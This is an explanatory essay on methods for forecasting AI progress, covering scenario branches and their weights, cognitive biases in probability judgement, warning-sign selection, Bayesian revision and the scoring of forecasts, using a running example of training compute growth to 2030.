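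Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, recommend using forecasts of AGI to structure scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. They compare this with defence planning. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because the consequences would be so serious. (Language models wrote most of the report's text, and the researchers describe correcting invented citations in the drafts. Its factual claims are therefore best checked at their sources, but readers can judge the advice for themselves.)

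The advice works when preparing for a scenario costs little compared with the harm the scenario would do. It helps less when a ministry has the money to prepare for only two scenarios out of five. The ministry then needs at least a rough idea of which are more likely, and if no one provides it, officials will rely on their own impressions.

### Why separate judgements add up to too much

Those impressions are unreliable because detail makes a future seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1982 with 115 people at an international forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations.

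Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983 that people gave an average estimate of 0.47% for an invasion and a break in diplomatic relations together, but 0.14% for the break alone. The two together can't be more likely than the break alone, because every future that contains both also contains the break. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. Each person saw only one version, so nobody had a chance to notice the contradiction.

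Scenario writers have good reasons to add causes and details, but these can also lead readers to think a branch is more likely. "Export rules cut off a leading developer's chips and its largest run falls behind" may sound more likely than "a leading developer's largest run falls behind", although the second statement also covers falling investment, power plant delays and every other cause.

Listing the parts of an outcome has a similar effect. In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed **support theory**, in which people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

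support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

People judge an event more likely when its parts are spelled out than when it is described generally, because a general description calls few possibilities to mind. Tversky and Koehler asked 120 Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. On average, the students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58%. When asked instead about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, they gave estimates that added up to 73%.

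A forecaster can raise the apparent probability of a compute slowdown by splitting it into a chip shortage, a power shortage and an investment slump. A branch labelled "something else happens" is likely to get too low a probability because it brings nothing specific to mind.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists to think through detailed futures for Canada and Japan. The futures were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have totalled 1, but after the exercise the probabilities they gave added up to well over 1. The effect was stronger among the people he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were generally his better forecasters. They could see how almost any of the futures might come about.

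Using scenarios to widen people's thinking can also make their probabilities worse. A forecaster who wants both broad thinking and good probabilities should separate the two tasks. People can first explore the branches in detail, then assign probabilities to short, plain descriptions of them.

### Branches that can carry weights

Probabilities can total 1 only if the branches exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Neither government set meets this condition. The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios aren't mutually exclusive, and that the real future will contain elements of each or move from one to another. Hobbs and colleagues say that their scenarios leave out some plausible outcomes, such as AI advancing rapidly until 2027 and then levelling off. If someone gave the five British scenarios 20% each, the total would have no clear meaning.

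For the running example, the forecaster can sort every possible outcome with three questions, asked in order:

1. Has a law, a war or another event outside the assumption record stopped a leading developer from training as it planned, or has the largest run grown more than 1,300-fold by 2030? If so, the outcome belongs to the **residual branch**, which collects everything that the named branches leave out.
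2. If not, has the training compute of the largest run grown at least 40-fold, or about 2.5× a year? If so, it belongs to the main branch.
3. Anything else belongs to the slow-compute branch.

If an outcome fits more than one branch, the order of the questions decides where it goes. For example, if a war stops chip shipments and the largest run grows only tenfold, the outcome goes to the residual branch, even though compute grew slowly. The 1,300 figure is just above what growth of 6× a year would give, and 6× is the top of the range in the assumption record.

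The residual needs a real share of the probability because forecasters' named cases often miss what happens. In early 2016, oil cost less than $40 a barrel. Paltsev notes that this was below the price in every scenario he compared, including projections less than two years old from two major energy agencies.

Working from the top down counteracts the tendency to give each branch too much probability. The forecaster first decides how much to give the residual, then divides the rest between the main and slow-compute branches. Someone who estimates each branch separately might arrive at 60%, 45% and 25%, which total 130%. Scaling these down to about 46%, 35% and 19% makes them add up to 100% but keeps any distortion in their relative sizes. If the slow-compute branch got 45% because it had the most vivid story, it is still too high after scaling.

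### The arithmetic of a long story

A branch with several steps can be unlikely even if every step is likely. Suppose completing a large training run in 2030 requires that investment holds up, new chip plants open on time, there is enough power, there is enough data, and the run finishes by December. If each step has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

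A step can be much more likely once the earlier ones have happened. For example, investment pays for chip plants and power, so the investment step might have an 80% chance and each of the four steps after it 95%, which gives about 65% for the whole sequence. A forecaster who judges each step in isolation and multiplies the results can make a fairly likely future look unlikely.

An outcome can still happen when one path to it fails. For instance, if one site lacks power, the developer might spread the run over several sites. The chance of a large run in 2030 should therefore be higher than 33%, which is the chance of this particular sequence.

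### Combining weights and conditional forecasts

Once the branches have weights, the forecaster estimates how likely an outcome would be in each branch. The outcome might be, to use invented numbers, that effective compute in 2030 is more than 1,000 times its 2026 level. The forecaster then multiplies each estimate by its branch's weight and adds the results to get the overall probability.

| Branch | Weight | Chance of over 1,000× in this branch | Contribution |
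|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 60% | 0.9 | 54% |
| Slow compute | 30% | 0.1 | 3% |
| Residual | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **62%** |

The 0.9 probability applies to the whole main branch, including outcomes well below 20,736×. In the slow-compute branch, the central figure of 432× is under the threshold, but the chance of reaching it isn't zero, because compute could grow somewhat faster than 2× a year or efficiency could hold up. The residual branch contains both stopped runs and extremely large ones, and its 0.5 reflects how little the forecaster knows about that mixture.

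Someone who used only the main branch would have said 90%. Most of the difference between that and the 62% total comes from the weight of the slow-compute branch. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the main branch to the slow one lowers the total by eight points, to 54%. Ignorance about the residual branch matters less, because the total would stay between 57% and 67% even if the chance within that branch could be anything from 0 to 100%.

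If the headline figure of 20,736× is the median of the main branch, it is no longer the median of the whole forecast once the branches are weighted. The main branch has a 60% probability, so it contributes 30 percentage points to the chance of exceeding 20,736×. The slow-compute branch adds almost nothing, and the residual adds at most about five points, so the overall chance is about a third. The forecaster can either publish a lower overall median or state that 20,736× is the median if compute doesn't slow.

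#### Checking for contradictions

The forecaster should also answer the question directly, before doing the sum. If the direct answer is 80%, the main branch would need a weight of 82.5% to match it, given the same conditional chances and a 10% residual. The forecaster then has to decide whether the slow branch should get only 7.5% or whether the direct answer was too high.

Splitting the question up also shows whether and why forecasters disagree. A second forecaster might give the slow-compute branch 40% and the main branch 50%, but think that effective compute has a 30% chance of passing 1,000× even if compute slows. The total is again 62% (45 + 12 + 5). The two forecasters appear to agree, but the second thinks a slowdown is more likely and less damaging, so they would give a government different advice about protecting the supply of chips. They need to debate how far algorithmic efficiency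 depends on compute.

### Choosing the conditional questions

Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts conditional on decisions. They point out that a policymaker who is told an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They suggest asking how the path of AI would differ under various investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

Conditional questions are easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster asks how capable AI will be in 2030 if governments restrict large training runs in 2028. Governments are more likely to do this if AI has been advancing alarmingly fast. AI in 2030 could therefore be more capable in the futures with restrictions than in those without, even if the restrictions slow progress. If a minister wants to know the effect of restrictions, the question should describe the state of AI in early 2028 and then ask what would follow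 from that state with and without them.

Forecasters also need a way to decide which conditions are worth asking about. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a method called **conditional trees**. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, about what events would substantially change their views on the risk from AI. The interviews produced 75 questions.

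Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and how their estimates would change with the answers to the interview questions. The interview questions that would resolve by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the popular AI questions taken from two forecasting platforms for comparison.

A question is informative in this sense if its answer is likely to change the forecast a lot. In the running example, suppose one question has a 60% chance of a "yes" that would raise the 62% to 80%, and a 40% chance of a "no" that would lower it to 35%. The average is still 62%, as coherent estimates require, but either answer would change the forecast by at least 18 percentage points. A question whose answers would only change it to 63% or 61% is hardly worth asking, even if its subject is interesting.

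The study is encouraging about interviews as a source of questions, but it covered only eight people and measured how much they expected to change their minds. Nobody can check soon whether those changes would make their forecasts of an outcome in 2100 more accurate. Questions about effective compute in 2030 would be a better test.

### The weight that would change a decision

Some organisations won't publish probabilities, and experts may disagree too widely to settle on any. Lempert and colleagues suggest starting with the candidate policies and looking for the conditions under which each would fail, rather than estimating probabilities first and then choosing a policy.

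Both approaches can use the same thousands of simulation runs. An analyst who starts from probabilities reports how often each outcome occurs. One who starts from a policy sorts the runs by whether the policy does well or badly, then looks for what the bad runs have in common. For the power company's substation, training compute might grow less than 2.5× a year in nearly all the bad runs, whatever happens to algorithmic efficiency.

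The analyst can then calculate how likely those conditions would have to be before the company should change its plan. Suppose the substation would earn $20 million if the largest runs keep growing and lose $30 million if they don't. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of slow growth is 40%, since 0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 30. An adviser who puts that chance at 15% and another who puts it at 35% should both favour building. Their disagreement would affect the decision only if their estimates were on opposite sides of 40%.

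The example gives the slow-compute branch a 30% probability, which is below the threshold. If the substation would also lose $30 million in the residual branch, the total probability of a loss is exactly 40% and the decision is a toss-up. The company would then gain more from studying the residual branch, or from building the substation in stages, than from debating whether the 30% should be 28%.

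This method still relies on judgement. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that analysts choose the models, the input ranges and the policies to compare, and that a policy can look safe because nobody tested a future in which it fails. They also accept that starting from probabilities may be more useful where science can set clear limits on the problem or where there are few ways to hedge. A four-year forecast of training compute is much closer to such a case than a century-long forecast of emissions, because it can start from growth records and the outcome will soon be known. Forecasters can reasonably publish rough probabilities for it, rounded to the nearest ten percentage points, alongside the threshold at which the decision would change.

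## Choosing warning signs and revising the forecast

The starting weights of 60% for the main branch, 30% for slow compute and 10% for the residual reflect what a forecaster could know in 2026. Chip orders, training runs and test results will add to that knowledge every year until 2030. A forecaster who decides in advance which of these to watch, and how each result would change the weights, is less likely to explain away evidence against the forecast or overreact to one surprise.

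### What makes a signpost useful

A good signpost gives different readings in different branches. Suppose the forecaster watches for a slow year, meaning one in which the largest training run grows less than 2.5×. If a slow year has a 15% chance in the main branch and a 70% chance in the slow-compute branch, seeing one is strong evidence of a slowdown. A new benchmark record might have a 95% chance in one branch and 90% in the other, so the forecaster would learn very little from it.

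The reading also has to arrive early enough to act on. A power company that needs three years to build a substation gains nothing from learning in late 2029 that the year's largest run was small. Chip orders and building permits give earlier warning, but they are weaker evidence because companies can cancel orders and delay construction. The power company could use an early signpost to start cheap preparations and a later one to commit large sums.

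The forecaster should write down the threshold, the data source and the date before any readings come in. Otherwise anyone attached to the main projection can call growth of 2.4× close enough. Outsiders can also check whether a threshold set in advance has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, names "dramatic acceleration" of AI development as a threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in November 2026, after METR reported on the company's internal research, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

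A signpost should also be hard to game. Developers can tune a model to a well-known benchmark, and the test questions sometimes end up in the training data. A developer looking for investors has a reason to exaggerate its next training run. Electricity use and chip shipments are harder to fake.

One way to find signposts is to work backwards from a branch. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* starts from Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 and describes what would have to happen before then for the prediction to be likely. It puts the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%. For the slow-compute branch, the forecaster might conclude that the branch is likely only if no large chip orders for 2029 have been placed by early 2028.

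### False alarms and late warnings

A more sensitive signpost catches more slowdowns but also raises more false alarms. The power company could pause its substation project after one slow year or wait for two in a row. If slow years occur independently within each branch, the two rules would perform as follows by the end of 2028.

| Rule | False alarm in the main branch | Alarm in the slow-compute branch | Earliest alarm |
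|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after one slow year | 28% | 91% | End of 2027 |
| Pause after two in a row | 2% | 49% | End of 2028 |

The better rule depends on what each mistake costs. If missing a slowdown costs the company $30 million, pausing after one slow year has the lower expected cost unless a needless pause costs more than about $25 million. This comparison leaves out the residual branch. It also understates the expected cost of the more patient rule, because by the end of 2028 the company may already have spent the money.

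### Updating the weights

If a slow year happens, the forecaster uses Bayes' rule to update the weight of each branch. She multiplies each weight by the chance of a slow year in that branch, then divides each result by the total of the results so that the new weights add up to 100%.

| Branch | Starting weight | Chance of a slow year | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 60% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 27% |
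| Slow compute | 30% | 0.7 | 0.21 | 64% |
| Residual | 10% | 0.3 | 0.03 | 9% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.33** | **100%** |

The chance that effective compute grows more than 1,000-fold by 2030 falls from 62% to about 35% if the chances within the branches stay the same. Some of them should probably change, because a slow year makes growth that large less likely even in the main branch. Lowering that branch's figure from 0.9 to 0.8 would bring the overall chance down to 33%. The probability of the slow-compute branch is now well above 40%, the level at which the substation stops being worth building.

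If the year isn't slow, the same calculation gives 76%, 13% and 10%. The slow-compute branch's weight, averaged over the two possible readings, is still 30%. A forecaster who expects that weight to rise whichever reading comes in should raise it now.

A second slow year would raise the probability of the slow-compute branch to 87% if the two years were independent. They may not be, since one late data centre could hold back the largest run in both years. If, after a first slow year, the chance of a second is 40% in the main branch, 80% in the slow-compute branch and 50% in the residual, the probability of the slow-compute branch rises only to 77%.

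### Readings that developers keep private

Outsiders can estimate how much compute a training run used even if the developer keeps the figure private, but only if they know about the run. If they miss this year's largest run, growth in training compute will look slower than it was.

Suppose that outsiders miss the largest run in a fifth of fast-growth years and record those years as slow. The chance of a slow reading is then 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.32 in the main branch, 0.76 in the slow-compute branch and 0.44 in the residual. A slow reading raises the probability of the slow-compute branch from 30% to 49%, instead of the 64% it would reach if no runs were hidden. That is still enough to pause the substation, but a forecaster who ignored the hidden runs would be much too confident.

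Unreleased models make AI progress harder to track. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal research. It found that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on a combined benchmark index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The acceleration came from internal models, including three that finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

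Inside access doesn't fully solve the problem either. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic removed some details from METR's report, which limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. A forecaster should therefore pair training compute with something outsiders can observe, such as the power capacity of new data centres. The forecaster should also be able to record "no reliable estimate", so that a lack of information isn't counted as a slow year.

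### RAND's triggers

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues propose two developments that should make planners revisit any plan that assumes AGI is far off. One is AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and the other is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

The trigger for software projects should specify a set of tasks and a success rate, since AI's time horizon varies greatly with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would therefore correspond to 240 hours, or six working weeks, on the easily checked tasks, but only 4 to 6 hours on the internal ones. Planners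 using different tasks could disagree about whether AI had passed the trigger or was still far from it.

The trigger for AI research has a similar gap, because someone has to decide how much human help the work can involve and still count as automated. It also relies on information that only developers have. Sarma and colleagues suggest that developers agree on a standard way to track it, but recognise that competition and fear of regulation may make them reluctant to share the results.

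They also choose different signposts for different policies. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests before release, while help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages. Governments would still have to prepare that help in advance, since new benefit and retraining programmes can take years to set up.

### A signpost that wore out

METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model fails half the time, was one of the best signposts for AI progress, but models are now almost too capable for this metric to measure. To estimate it, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. As models improve, fewer of its tasks are that long, and the estimate comes to depend on a handful of results.

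In December 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the upper limit of the estimate was over 20 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR thought the high upper limit was probably noise from limited test data. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

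The 12-hour reading of February 2026 was less than half a doubling below that ceiling. A year later the horizon would be about 39 hours if it doubled every seven months, or 96 hours if it doubled every four. METR could not reliably distinguish between these outcomes using its existing tasks.

Forecasters should choose a replacement for a measure before it stops working, and track both for a time so they can convert results from one to the other. Sarma and colleagues suggest using several tests that will lose their usefulness at different rates, including some that developers never see in advance.

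### Attaching actions to thresholds

A signpost can also be part of a plan for responding to its reading. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues described one way to do this in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners work out the conditions under which each possible action would stop meeting its goal. For example, a sea wall might be good enough until the sea has risen half a metre. They then map which actions could follow which, and start with one that keeps good options open. The signal to begin the next action has to come before the current one fails, because the next one takes time to put in place.

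Suppose a power company's existing line can carry 300 megawatts (MW) to a data centre, demand is growing by 50 MW a year, and a new substation takes three years to build. The company has to start building when demand reaches 300 − 3 × 50 = 150 MW. If demand starts growing by 100 MW a year, that threshold falls to zero, so the company should already have started. The company therefore needs to watch the growth rate as closely as demand.

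England's Environment Agency uses an adaptive pathway to protect London from flooding. Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, tracks indicators such as sea level and the condition of flood defences. After a ten-year review, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It plans to decide by 2040 how to upgrade or replace the Barrier, so that the new defence is ready by 2070.

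This approach is harder to apply to AI than to sea level, which rises slowly and which people agree on how to measure. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating AI indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, because people dispute what crossing a threshold means and the right response depends on circumstances. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and other remarkable thresholds, and that no single one changed policy dramatically.

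That record could equally support firmer commitments, since thresholds with no action attached are easy to ignore. A sensible compromise is for some thresholds to trigger cheap, reversible actions automatically, such as pausing an equipment order, and for the others to trigger a review by a fixed date.

### How the Government Office for Science revised its scenarios

An annex to the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios matches each one to its closest predecessor from 2023 and explains the main changes.

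| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main changes in score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access 1 to 2; adoption 2 to 1 | Open models would still be fairly accessible; this is the lowest plausible adoption |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability 3 to 1 | The scenario should show AI progress slowing |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption 3 to 5 | Widespread job losses need many firms to adopt AI |
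| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety 4 to 1; cooperation 2 to 1 | To bring out misaligned AI (systems that don't act as intended) and the AI race |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | – | Overlap between the two |
| – | Augmented Growth | New | To show capable AI that hasn't replaced most workers, and progress on safety |

The annex makes the revision unusually easy to follow, but the scores are a poor guide to how the world changed. AI had become far more capable since 2023, yet the office lowered the capability score in one scenario from 3 to 1 because it wanted the scenario to represent a slowdown and had updated what the ends of its scales mean. The change to Transformation Economy corrects the scenario's reasoning, since AI that few firms use can't displace workers throughout the economy.

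The merger is harder to justify from the scores. Unpredictable Advanced AI and the Knife's Edge were 11 points apart on the office's original scales, while two other pairs were only 5 points apart. They overlapped in theme, since both involved misaligned AI. Merging them dropped the only 2023 scenario with high capability and low use. Neither edition gives probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether the office now thinks a slowdown is less likely than it did in 2023.

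### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes dated, numerical forecasts. Until August 2026 its main milestone was the Automated Coder, AI so good that a leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November it switched to the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone reached when a developer would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

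| Date | Forecast | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder: median of late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizon; a lower requirement for automation |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Two new methods; changes to the model |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

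In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 months in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 months in Lifland's, after METR revised its measurements and tested new models. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is mostly personal judgement, whereas others can check the data behind the new doubling time.

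Forecasts based on time horizons had a deeper weakness, because nobody knew which time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) addressed this by adding two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on the revenue of the leading AI developer. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs to each.

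The AI Futures Project also clarified in August that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its members had not previously been consistent about this. A forecast that makes this assumption will give earlier dates than one that allows for government limits, even if nobody has changed their mind about the technology.

The November revision came after the model underestimated how much AI progress would speed up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report to estimate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

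One of their responses was to keep only the model runs that matched the new figure. This gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, while simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Filtering like this is a legitimate update if the model is sound, but a figure that was unlikely under the model is also evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of a model that gives an observation a 4% chance, and thinks the observation would have a 30% chance if the model were wrong. After seeing it, the forecaster should be about 55% sure of the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

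### Deciding what to change

New evidence can justify changing a weight, a driver value, the response rule or the set of branches. Forecasters who don't say which they changed make it hard for anyone else to judge the revision.

| Change | Example | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Slow compute rises from 30% to 64% | A reading that is much likelier in one branch than in another |
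| Driver value | Compute growth in the main projection rises from 4× to 5× a year | Better or newer measurements of that driver |
| Response rule | Efficiency starts to depend on how much AI helps researchers | The drivers behave as expected but the result doesn't, or research finds a missing link |
| Set of branches | The main branch splits in two | A plausible future that would need a different response but has no branch of its own |

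Changing the weights is appropriate when the branches still describe the possibilities well. If the forecaster also lowers compute growth in the main branch because of the same slow year, slow years become more likely in that branch, and the original 15% chance no longer applies. If the chance becomes 30%, the slow-compute branch should rise to 50%. Keeping the 15% figure would raise it to 64% by counting the same evidence twice.

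METR's findings about Anthropic call for a different change. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so the findings give no reason to raise the assumed 4× annual growth in compute. If equal percentage gains in effective compute add equal amounts to the benchmark index, as the AI Futures Project assumes, progress at 1.9 times the old rate would mean effective compute growing about 112× a year instead of the example's 12×. With compute still growing 4× a year, efficiency would have to grow 28× a year, far above the assumption record's range of 2× to 6×.

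Putting 28× into the main projection based on one developer's internal results would be rash, but the gap is too large to treat as an ordinary good year. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself, so the forecaster should consider a response rule in which better AI speeds up algorithmic progress.

The three questions that sort outcomes cover only outside disruption and training compute, so a future with ordinary compute growth and explosive efficiency gains would fall in the main branch. The forecaster could split that branch's 60% into, say, 45% for steady efficiency gains and 15% for accelerating ones. The slow-compute and residual weights would stay the same, and the two new weights would sum to the old one, so readers could still compare the revised forecast with the original.

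## Checking a branched forecast before and after the date it describes

After each revision, the older version stays on the record, and people who relied on it will want to know how good it was. Before 2030 they can only examine how the forecaster built it, but afterwards they can also compare it with what happened. A fair comparison has to cover more than the headline figure.

### Tests to apply before the date

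A reader can apply four tests to a published forecast without knowing anything about the future.

| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| The forecast quantity is measurable | Two people could look at the same records in 2030 and disagree about the result |
| The forecaster has stated the response rule | A reader can't work out what a different driver value would do to the headline figure |
| The drivers in each branch are consistent | One driver changes, closely related ones stay the same, and nobody explains why |
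| Each assumption that carries the conclusion has a branch | An assumption could fail and change the result severalfold, but no branch covers the failure |

A reader can test the response rule by trying to reproduce the headline figure with a calculator. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) describe such a case in *What Can History Teach Us?*, a review of long-range US energy forecasts. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis had spent several years and millions of dollars on an energy study. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar there, reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of the key input assumptions. He concluded that the projections were opinion rather than credible scientific analysis. That is a little harsh, since a rule that anyone can check is better than no rule. But he had shown that the assumptions determined nearly all of the results, so readers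 should argue about the assumptions.

A graph for President Nixon's 1973 "Project Independence" showed US oil imports falling to zero by 1980. According to Craig and colleagues, it had little or no analytical basis, so there was no analysis to reproduce. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

A forecaster can sometimes find an inconsistency by checking a single driver. In the 1960s, Chauncey Starr extended a trend in which the share of US energy used to generate electricity grew by 2.6% a year. The trend implied a share of 50% by the end of the century, but the actual share in 2000 was 33%. At that growth rate, a share of 50% would pass 100%, which is impossible, about 27 years later. A trend that has to break eventually may well break before the forecast date, so the forecaster should explain why it won't.

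The running example fails the last test. Algorithmic efficiency had the largest effect in the sensitivity test, yet none of the three branches covers a slowdown in efficiency alone. If such a slowdown cut the result to 1,296×, the outcome would still fall in the main branch, whose headline figure is 20,736×. The revision split off a branch for accelerating efficiency gains, and the forecaster should add another for a slowdown.

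### Scoring the branch that happened

A contingency branch is a conditional forecast, so the outcome can count against it only if its condition holds. Suppose we find by 2031 that training compute grew 3× a year, or 81-fold over the four years, and that effective compute reached 6,561 times its 2026 level. Compute grew more than 40-fold, so the main branch applies, and its projection of 20,736× was 3.2 times too high. The slow-compute branch's projection of 432× remains untested, because nobody has seen what happens to efficiency when compute grows only 2× a year.

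Critics sometimes judge a forecast by a branch whose assumptions did not hold. In 1988, James Hansen of NASA and his colleagues published three projections of global warming, each assuming different growth in greenhouse gases, and described the middle one, scenario B, as perhaps the most plausible. Ten years later the climatologist Patrick Michaels told a committee of the US Congress that the forecast had failed, but he compared observed temperatures with scenario A alone. Greenhouse gases had grown more slowly than scenario A assumed, so the comparison was a poor test of Hansen's model.

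The weights on the branches are easier to score, because they make a claim about which condition will occur. The **Brier score** adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the branch that happened and 0 for the others. Lower is better. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the main branch occurring, the score is

(0.6 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.26.

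An uninformed guess that gave each branch a third would have scored 0.67. If the slow-compute branch had occurred, the forecaster's weights would have scored 0.86, which is worse than the uninformed guess. A single outcome can't show whether 60% was the right weight, but scoring consistently lower than equal weights over many forecasts is good evidence of skill.

A set of branches without weights is much harder to check against what happens. The OECD's four rules for METR's time horizon imply growth of between 2× and about 40,000× over 56 months. Almost any outcome will be close to one of the four or between two of them, and a defender can point to the nearest one afterwards. An outcome within the set's range is therefore no evidence that its makers could foresee anything.

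If forecasters publish a range with a probability, a score can penalise width. For an 80% range on a log10 scale, one standard score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it. (The ten is 2 divided by the 20% chance of a miss, which makes it best to state the range one really believes.) Compare two invented forecasts of effective compute:

| 80% range | Width | Score if the outcome is 6,561× | Score if it is 1,296× |
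|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000× to 80,000× | 1.2 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100× to 1,000,000× | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A wide range never scores well. It scores better than a narrow range only when the narrow one misses the outcome by a large margin, so a forecaster can't score well by covering every possible outcome.

Forecasts can differ widely and still all fall on the same side of the outcome. Craig and colleagues compared dozens of 1970s forecasts of US energy use in 2000 with the actual figure. The forecasts varied enormously, and actual use was at the very bottom of their range. Most forecasters had not foreseen how much more efficiently the economy would use energy in response to the oil shocks, so a reader who treated the spread of forecasts as a measure of uncertainty would have been misled.

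### Separating driver error from rule error

The exact conditions assumed in a forecast rarely occur. In the example, compute grew 3× a year, a rate used in neither the main projection nor the slow-compute branch. The scorer can then put the drivers' actual values into the published response rule and recalculate the forecast. The gap between the published forecast and the recalculated one is the **driver error**, and the gap between the recalculated forecast and the outcome is the **rule error**.

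Suppose the forecaster had published the fully linked rule, in which efficiency growth follows compute growth in proportion. Growth of 3× a year is 0.79 times as fast as growth of 4× on a logarithmic scale, so efficiency should have grown 3 to the power 0.79, or about 2.39× a year. The rerun is

(3 × 2.39)⁴ ≈ 2,636 times the 2026 level.

The published forecast of 20,736× is 7.9 times the rerun, so the wrong compute figure made the forecast too high by a factor of 7.9. The outcome of 6,561× is 2.5 times the rerun, so the rule made the forecast too low by a factor of 2.5. The two errors partly cancel, so the published forecast is too high by a factor of only 7.9 ÷ 2.5, or about 3.2.

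A forecaster who saw only the 3.2 might correct the compute assumption and keep the rule. If the rule is too pessimistic, the next forecast will then be too low even with an accurate compute figure.

All three versions of the link give 20,736× when compute grows 4× a year, but how the miss is divided depends on which version the forecaster published.

| Published rule | Rerun with actual compute | Driver error | Rule error |
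|---|---|---|---|
| All of efficiency growth follows compute | 2,636× | 7.9 times too high | 2.5 times too low |
| Half of it follows | 4,159× | 5.0 times too high | 1.6 times too low |
| None of it follows | 6,561× | 3.2 times too high | None |

If the forecaster hadn't committed to a rule in 2026, she could wait until 2031, choose the last row, and claim to have understood AI progress perfectly. The result would also look perfect if she treated efficiency as a driver and entered its actual value, because the two drivers would then give the outcome by definition. A rerun tests a rule only when the rule has to predict something that the scorer hasn't already entered.

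A rule error does not prove that the rule was wrong. The invented standard deviation for four years of efficiency growth was 0.5 on the log10 scale, a factor of about 3.2. A miss by a factor of 2.5 is well within that, so it is only weak evidence against the link. Several forecasts with errors in the same direction would be much stronger evidence.

When several drivers are wrong, the order in which a scorer corrects them can also matter. Suppose a forecaster expected chips and power each to allow a run 512 times larger, but each allowed a run only 256 times larger. The scarcer input limits the size of the run, so correcting either driver first halves the result, and correcting the other afterwards changes nothing. The scorer would then attribute the whole error to whichever driver was corrected first. Scorers can avoid this by reporting the results for both orders.

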